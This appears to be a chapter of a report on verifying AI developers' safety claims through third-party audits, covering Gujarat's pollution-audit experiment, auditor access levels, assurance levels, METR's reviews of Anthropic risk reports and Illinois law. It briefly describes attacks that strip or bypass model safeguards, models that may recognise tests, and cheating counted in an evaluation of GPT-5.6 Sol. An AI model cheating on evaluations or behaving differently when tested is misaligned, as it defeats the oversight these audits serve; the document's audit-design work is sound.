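The best evidence on how selection and payment affect auditors comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Private audit firms visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and wastewater, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator.

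Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the system had decent formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

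The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
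- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

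Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 84.5% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with 55.7% of the back-checks. So at least a third of the readings that auditors had reported as legal were over the limit when the colleges measured them.

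Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some cheating apparently continued, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, while back-checks placed 14% there. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

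About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so plants slightly over it had little reason to improve.

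Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. But it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else might have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. A higher fee achieves little if the plant can bribe the auditor and nobody checks, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

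In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. J-PAL's account includes no new figures on how accurate the audits have been since.

### What carries over to AI

Probably the most useful finding for AI is that the same firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed. A reader of an AI evaluation should therefore ask about the evaluator's contract as well as its reputation. Gujarat's later system also suggests that developers could keep paying for their own audits if they could neither choose the auditor nor bargain over the fee. For example, they could pay into a common fund, and a body outside their control could assign the work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgently exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but nobody has run an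 experiment like Gujarat's on AI evaluators.

Limits on how long an auditor may serve one client look less promising on their own. Gujarat had a three-year limit before the experiment, and its audits were still unreliable.

Back-checks would transfer well to tests like the one for Claim A. A second laboratory could rerun a random 20% of the batches of requests, using the saved settings. If the first evaluator had falsified ten batches, the second laboratory would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of picking at least one of them. The reruns would also catch honest mistakes, such as the wrong settings that forced OpenAI to revise Astra's health scores.

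But the back-checks in Gujarat compared two measurements of the same thing, taken with the same standard equipment and judged against a legal limit. AI evaluation rarely has all of that. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, so two honest, careful evaluators could disagree widely. Paying evaluators to match a back-check would then reward them for using the back-checker's methods. Claims about a company's conduct are even harder to check, because nobody can repeat the observation of a past event such as a safety meeting.

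Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that did roughly the same work. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons, and a lottery might give that job to a team of cyber specialists. Choosing at random from a short list in each field would be more practical, but it would offer little protection if the list had only two names.

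The largest difference may be the consequences of a bad report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator in Gujarat had cut off the water or power of about one plant in ten. Honest audits led to cleaner plants because the owners had reason to fear them. An AI developer that gets a bad report under a voluntary pledge may face only embarrassment. The auditors in Gujarat could also enter the plants and take samples, while an AI evaluator usually has to negotiate for access.

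### What each kind of access is for

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model itself, including its weights and the signals that pass through it as it runs. Outside-the-box access covers other information about the model, such as its training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. The table divides these kinds further and gives, for each, a claim about Model X that nobody can properly check without that access.

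| Access | What the checker can do | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only use | Send requests to the public product and read the replies | The public app gives usable help to fewer than 1 in 1,000 malicious requests |
| A version without safeguards | Repeat the requests with the filters off and refusals reduced as far as possible | Model X could not write working ransomware even if nothing held it back |
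| Model internals | Study the weights and internal signals, and retrain a copy | No secret phrase in a prompt switches off Model X's refusals |
| Training information | Search the data and read how the developer trained the model | The developer kept hacking manuals and the test questions out of the training data |
| Documents | Read release records, internal test results and minutes | Every model change in the past year passed a documented safety review before launch |
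| Staff interviews | Ask people in private what happened | Reviewers can stop a launch without harming their careers |

Query-only access is the weakest kind, but the other kinds cannot replace it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum needed for an informative audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Query-only access provides most of the evidence on Claim A.

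The main weakness of query-only testing is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave. Queries also don't show which part of the product caused a refusal. If Model X refuses all 3,000 requests, the refusals may come from the model itself or from a separate filter blocking a model that would have complied. The difference matters to a bank that wants to run the model behind its own filters, and only tests with the developer's filters off could reveal it.

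Access to internals makes attacks much more efficient. An attacker with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of relying on trial and error. Some of these prompts look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an openly available model, and then found that they also worked on the closed ones. Denying auditors access to the weights therefore does not prevent attackers from using such methods.

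An auditor who can retrain a copy of Model X can check a different kind of claim, such as that the model would stay safe if stolen. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further training on harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. Asking the original model ordinary questions would not have revealed how easily its safety training could be removed.

Casper and colleagues use flattery as an example of what access to internals can add. Suppose a developer claims that a model does not adjust its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it doesn't. An auditor who can also see the internal signals can train a small program to detect from them whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the program cannot detect this, the model probably isn't using that information. Casper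 and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect. The result would be better evidence than a collection of good conversations, but it isn't proof, because the program may be too weak to find what is there. The same weakness affects any search of Model X's internals for signs that it recognises a test, which is the weak point of sub-claim A5.

Researchers who searched widely used public training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Outsiders with access to a model's training data can also check whether it saw the test questions in advance. Access to internal test results helps them avoid repeating the developer's work and can reveal abandoned runs that never appeared in a published report.

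The developer chooses which documents the auditor sees, and interviews can partly make up for this. An engineer may remember a launch that is missing from the review log. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Privacy matters because few employees will describe a rushed launch with their manager in the room. Their recollections are still only testimony, so the auditor should look for a record that confirms them.

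Some checks need only part of what the table lists. An auditor can settle Claim B without access to the weights, and retraining a copy of the model would add nothing. Casper and colleagues conclude that more scrutiny requires more access, and that readers must know what access the auditors had to interpret an audit properly. A report on Model X should therefore list what the evaluators saw, what they requested but did not receive, and which conclusions depend on the developer's unverified statements.

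### Why developers limit access, and what can be done

The most serious objection to giving evaluators deep access is security. Weights are easy to copy, and a thief who got Model X's weights could run it without its safeguards. Developers have trade secrets in their data and methods, and an evaluator who learns them may later work for a competitor. Deep audits also take up engineers' time. Casper and colleagues add that developers have a less respectable motive for limiting access, since it may expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage their reputation or make them legally liable.

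The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. It treats them as a complement to internal assessment, to be used where appropriate. This leaves open who decides when they are appropriate, though at present the developer usually does.

There are practical answers to the security problem:

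- **On-site review.** Auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, so the weights never leave. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. It is expensive, and the auditors depend on the developer's equipment.
- **Restricted teams.** Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust those colleagues' account of it.
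- **Secure remote access.** The auditors write an analysis and the developer's servers run it on the real model, returning results but not the weights. In one version, auditors first build their tests on a mock model that they can inspect freely.

Remote access needs careful design because a clever recipient could use some results to reconstruct the model's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets a developer object to a particular request and has someone rule on the objection. Without an outside ruling, the developer could cite security to refuse any request it found awkward.

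Trade secrets are a more familiar problem. Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts, under contracts, professional standards and laws against exploiting what they learn. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies often hire researchers from one another. But they doubt whether, without outside legal backing, a company could hold auditors to confidentiality as firmly as it holds its employees.

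Cost is a harder objection to answer. Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive, smaller developers won't be able to take part. Giving evaluators only the access a claim requires would reduce the cost, as would reusing secure rooms and software across audits. Very cheap audits are also risky, as Gujarat's 24,000-rupee reports showed. If an evaluator published its hours and fee, readers would have some idea whether it could have done the work it describes.

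None of these arrangements helps researchers who have no contract. Someone who tests Model X for jailbreaks sends the same malicious requests as a criminal, so the developer may close the account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules will not be penalised for it. The rules might forbid using a jailbreak against real victims and require the researcher to tell the developer before publishing. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for research and auditing, on condition that researchers follow established good practice. They want to avoid a liability gap in which nobody is responsible for harm caused by a careless tester. A safe harbour protects only the access a researcher already has as a customer, so it does not let them see the model's weights or the minutes of safety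 meetings.

### The dispute over today's evaluators

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported in the autumn that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Several companies had called for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for a time. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed the idea and asked for the same access as highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data. It also wanted each company to take in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for the company to rely on one friendly evaluator.

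OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported in November that the pilot programme looked much more restrictive. The pilot may widen later, but until it does, readers should not assume that its reports are based on everything employees can see. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) similarly asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

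Other critics question the evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who move back and forth. He says AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves their company and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father, an investor in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

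The example is exaggerated, but the gaps would be easy to close. A contract for Model X could require evaluators to declare their jobs, consulting work and close family ties from the past three years, and forbid them to discuss employment with the developer until a year after the report. The signatories of the forum's letter concede that far more work is necessary. They also have interests of their own, since they include the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI and are asking companies to bring in organisations like these.

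*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long worried about AI. Such ties might bias an evaluator towards finding danger, the opposite of the bias that a developer's money would create. Both the ties and the money are worth disclosing, but neither shows that a particular result is wrong. A back-check by a team with different backers would test the result better than an argument about motives.

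The White House accord does not define a qualified auditor, so it leaves these disputes to the companies. Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour, and wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would probably bring the firm business. But Desai is right about the accord, as anyone can confirm by reading it. Desai's view of who is competent deserves more caution, although it does not simply favour firms like Schellman. Technical evaluators know how models fail and assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls, but Desai argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

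Lawmakers may have to decide who checks AI developers and what the evaluators can see. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and legislators are still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A mandatory audit could do all three if the developer chose the evaluator and set the scope, and the developer could still cite the audit in court as proof that it had been careful.

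## How a third-party audit of an AI developer is carried out

Suppose the developer of Model X hires an auditor in January to check Claim B, that every model change in the past year passed a documented safety review before launch. They first sign a contract that sets out the scope, access and terms of publication, then agree on the criteria. Claim B's terms already define a change, but not a review, a pass or a launch. If the engineers date a launch from the general release and the auditor dates it from the first trial with real users, they will find out in March that they have been checking different dates.

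An auditor can take criteria from laws, industry standards or the developer's own promises. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the field has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use, so the auditor will have to write some itself. They recommend that the auditor register its questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, as many scientists do with experiments. If the auditor later has to widen the scope, it can log the change with a date and a reason.

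### Risks and controls

The auditor next lists the risks in scope and the controls for them. A control is anything a company does routinely to prevent or catch a particular failure, such as the review before a launch. For an audit of a whole company, Brundage and colleagues name four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with data and models, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, the auditor asks which control addresses it, who runs the control and what record it leaves. The list for Model X might show five controls against cyber misuse and none that would stop an employee from copying the weights. That gap doesn't affect Claim B, but the board should know about it.

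To check a control's design, the auditor asks whether it would prevent the failure if everybody followed it. For the safety review, the auditor reads the rule, sees who has to sign, and tries to launch a dummy change without a signature in a copy of the release system. If the software lets the change through, the design is flawed, however careful the staff are. To check a control's operation, the auditor uses records from the whole year to find out whether people ran it throughout. Accountants make the same distinction when they report on cloud providers and similar companies. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how the controls worked over a period of months.

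Anthropic's filters against biological weapons show why auditors need to check separately that safeguards are running. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company disclosed in August that the filters had been off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors, and that it downgraded a verdict from its February report. An auditor who studied the filters' design, or tested them in the public app, would have had no reason to notice the gap. To find it, an auditor would need to list every route by which people reach the models and check that the filters were on for each one.

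### What 59 reviews show

The developer of Model X gives the auditor a list of 400 changes. The auditor draws 59 at random and finds a review for each, dated before the launch. With no failures among the 59, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the 400 lacked a review (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). The true bound is slightly tighter, because 59 is a sizeable part of 400. If 19 of the changes (4.75%) had lacked a review, a sample of this size would have missed all 19 only 4.5% of the time.

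But Claim B covers *every* change, and a sample is poor at finding a rare exception.

| Changes without a review, out of 400 | Chance that the 59 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 72% |
| 20 | 96% |

This developer launches about eight changes a week, so if reviews lapsed for one week over a holiday, the auditor would have a 28% chance of missing the lapse. To have a 95% chance of catching a single unreviewed change, the auditor would need to examine 380 of the 400 changes, which is almost as much work as examining them all.

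A short program can compare the review date with the launch date for all 400 changes, so the auditor can save the sample of 59 for work that needs a person. The program should use the dates the computer system recorded, since anybody can type an earlier date on a form.

The dates do not show whether the reviews were any good. To find out, the auditor could ask a specialist to redo ten of the 59 reviews from the original material, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The system's logs can also reveal inadequate reviews. If a reviewer opened a 200-page test report at 4:50 and approved the launch at 4:54, they did not have time to review it properly.

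They also don't show whether a reviewer could have stopped a launch. The best evidence would be a launch that a reviewer stopped, and what happened next. If no launch was stopped that year, the auditor can look for reviews that raised objections and check whether anything changed before the launch. It should also find out who is technically able to release a model without approval, and ask reviewers in private whether anyone has pressured them.

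The list itself may be the biggest weakness, so the auditor also needs the servers' own records of what was running. Suppose those records show 430 changes, and nobody reviewed the 30 that are missing from the list. Then 7% of the year's changes lacked a review, but any sample of 59 from the list would still have been clean because it could not have included those 30.

### Corrections and the conclusion

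The auditor then sends the developer a draft. Brundage and colleagues think the developer should have set opportunities to correct factual errors, supply evidence that the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. They also want its responses recorded and unresolved disputes sent to arbitration. For example, the developer can correct the draft by producing a review of a change that the auditor could not find, with a date recorded by the system. If it instead asks the auditor to ignore two unreviewed changes because they were minor, it is trying to change the criteria after seeing the result.

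Companies can often fix problems before the report comes out, so a favourable report may describe a company as it was after the auditor's visit. Such fixes are useful when a claim is about the present, but they cannot make Claim B true, because a review written in February for a launch the previous October is one of the results that refute it.

An auditor words its conclusion according to how much work it did. Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor mostly asks questions, reads documents and follows up anything odd. It then reports in the negative: "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the developer launched changes without a review." For reasonable assurance, it tests enough to give a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the developer reviewed every change before launch." Reasonable assurance is high but never absolute. A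 hurried reader may think both statements confirm that every change was reviewed, but an auditor who looked at very little could truthfully write the first one.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels adapt this idea to AI developers. Brundage and colleagues define each level by what the auditor examines and what a reader still has to take on trust. The costs are their own rough estimates.

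| Level | Scope | Access | Time and cost | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company states, including that its practice matches its documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
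| AAL-3, high | In principle, everything the company does | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks |

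In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, AAL-3 as at least very difficult, and AAL-4 as then infeasible. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 was expected to be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if somebody invested heavily and soon.

At AAL-1, an auditor checking Claim B would read the review policy, interview a few people and largely accept the list of 400. The sample of 59 belongs at AAL-2, where one of the paper's example conclusions is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". An AAL-2 auditor may catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a company that hides changes on purpose. To catch deliberate hiding, the auditor needs to watch launches as they happen, which starts at AAL-3.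 AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat, such as one government checking whether another is keeping to an agreement.

Some of the technology for the upper levels now exists in early form. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, reported in August. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Both sides approved the code that would run there, and then AVERI's questions and Google's weights entered the enclave encrypted. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its run. This addresses two old worries, that a developer will learn the test questions and that an auditor will leak the model. But the pilot was a single evaluation of one lightweight model, and AAL-3 would require continuous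 access to everything the company runs.

### Why auditors examine the whole company

Customers mostly want to know about the product they use, but the upper levels cover the entire company because an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the risk. Brundage and colleagues give four ways this can happen. Model X's public app may be the safest of a dozen versions, one of which the staff use with no filters. The developer may change a filter or a system prompt after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when Model X refuses to write ransomware but will write each piece of it in a different conversation. And even if the app is well protected, a thief may copy the weights from a training server and run them without the safeguards.

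They therefore want the lead auditor to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware is included because records of computing use can reveal a large training run or internal system that nobody mentioned. Governance is included because, to decide how much to trust a document, an auditor has to know who wrote it and what would have happened to them if they had written something else.

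METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, a risk that customers could never have tested for themselves. All four companies took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March.

A company-wide audit costs more and usually reaches a vaguer conclusion. A bank that only wants to know whether Model X's filters resist ordinary customers would learn more from the test for Claim A.

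### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A series of reviews by METR is the closest thing to a public record of such audits. Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR examines the arguments. Brundage and colleagues count the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the earliest AAL-1 audits.

A review from spring 2026 shows the process in the most detail. In its February report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. One fear is that a model able to do AI research by itself would speed up AI progress dangerously. Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level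 researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. The reviewers could also use material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

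METR disputed much of what Anthropic had made of the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at zero would both have ticked it.
- Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and not the other 11, to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries.
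- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic's statement about "none of the participants" had in effect counted a missing answer as a no.
- The survey's opening lines told employees that it was a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also found a gap in the argument. Even if Opus 4.6 could not replace researchers completely, a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction might still speed up progress enormously.

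Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Reporting only that METR agreed would therefore leave out most of what it found.

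The review began on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The first version assessed the report as it stood. The second left out two objections, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. METR published both versions, explained the difference and advised readers to use the first (METR, 2026). That was wise, since expected corrections still have to be checked in the new text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

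METR published three more documents in the autumn, all on the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of that report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and redacted nothing.

By November, Anthropic had begun to give a METR team far more access, similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The criteria changed between the spring review and this one, which matters when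 comparing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

METR stated its overall conclusions about risk without restriction in its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

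*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what access to a private version can add. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how close the estimate was to two.

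METR had deeper access for its November assessment than for its lightweight October review. Its November conclusions rest on better evidence, but readers have to trust METR on more of them. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review but redacted most of the key evidence from the November assessment, presumably because METR had by then seen many more secrets.

### Reading an audit report

A reader should start with the audit report's scope. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state which risks the auditor assessed, at what level of assurance, and what it left out and why. Skipping Model X's training data for lack of time leaves a question open, but a developer's refusal to provide the data is also evidence about the developer. In other industries, an auditor can hold an unjustified refusal against the company, and Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI.

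Readers should also check which models the report covers. METR's spring review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models but specifically excluded the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview, so a customer reading it in May could not take it as a judgement on Anthropic's best model.

Readers of a redacted report need to know whether its conclusions depend on what is missing. METR addresses this at the top of its reports. For the four-company pilot, it stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, nothing else important to its conclusions had been removed. That statement lets a reader follow METR's reasoning nearly in full, which the November assessment does not allow. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if the public gets only a summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair.

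The auditor then states a conclusion, and AI auditors could borrow the terms that financial auditors use. An unqualified opinion means the auditor found the claim true in every respect that matters. A qualified opinion contains an exception, an adverse opinion means the claim is false, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide. For Claim B, a qualified conclusion might read: "Except for launches between 1 and 21 March, for which the developer could not produce server records, we conclude that every model change passed a documented safety review." There could be a couple of dozen changes in those three weeks that the auditor could not check, and a developer quoting the report in an advertisement could easily drop everything before "we conclude".

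Even an unqualified opinion means less than many people think. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. For Claim B, the auditor would have promised only an opinion on whether reviews took place, not an assurance that Model X is safe.

### Box-ticking and who checks the auditors

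Auditing Claim B can easily become a form-filling exercise. After the first audit, the developer knows that the auditor looks for a dated review, and the easiest way to pass the second is to produce dated reviews. Critics fear that AI audits generally will go this way, with auditors confirming paperwork while the actual risks move elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues share this worry. A measure that becomes a target stops measuring what it was meant to measure, and standards that committees revise every few years cannot keep up with models that change within months. Looser standards, however, make it easier for developers to find a lenient auditor.

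One proposal is to set general goals for audits, let the detailed methods change as AI does, and create a body to oversee the auditors. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would be a non-profit organisation whose standards need government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their credentials for serious failures. To keep the AI and auditing industries from capturing it, a significant part of its board would come from outside both, and several governments might share the power to appoint members.

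The record in finance moderately supports this proposal. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even after the reforms that followed Enron, financial auditing has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest and with procedures that miss the larger problem. Inspections can become box-ticking too. The most promising part of the plan is probably its suggestion that a second auditor, with the same access, sometimes repeat an audit from the beginning. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, this compares findings instead of paperwork. If the second auditor found the 30 changes missing from Model X's list, the first could not defend the audit by pointing to well-kept files.

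An oversight body with real powers would need legislation, which takes time. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are.

Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the science does not yet support talk of verifying and auditing, at least on the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks companies' claims about that risk are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about the risk and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

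This argument is persuasive about loss of control, where nobody has settled how to measure the danger and an auditor would have few criteria worth applying. It has less force against Claim B, which is precise enough to check today. Publication is also limited because, as Cotra acknowledges, developers will insist on redacting some commercial secrets. An oversight body's inspectors could read the unredacted file and compare METR's November conclusions with the evidence that Anthropic removed, which METR's readers cannot do.

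## What current laws, government reviews and certificates verify

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. From 2028, the largest developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether they complied with the state's AI safety law and with the safety frameworks they wrote themselves. A company can comply with both and still release a dangerous model. California's new rules for auditors, the federal government's tests of unreleased models and the certificates that companies show their customers leave similar gaps.

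### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Senate passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. That made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

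The Act's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins (2026) noted that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty begins a year later. The White House accord sets an earlier deadline for audits. Stan reported that its six signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. However, Illinois can sue a company for not having an audit.

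Under the Act, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With each new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models that its own staff use, normally every three months. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties and describes any material departures. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

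The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat used to. Under the Act, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. But the same firm can audit the same developer year after year, and the Act doesn't stop a developer from sounding out several firms and hiring the most lenient.

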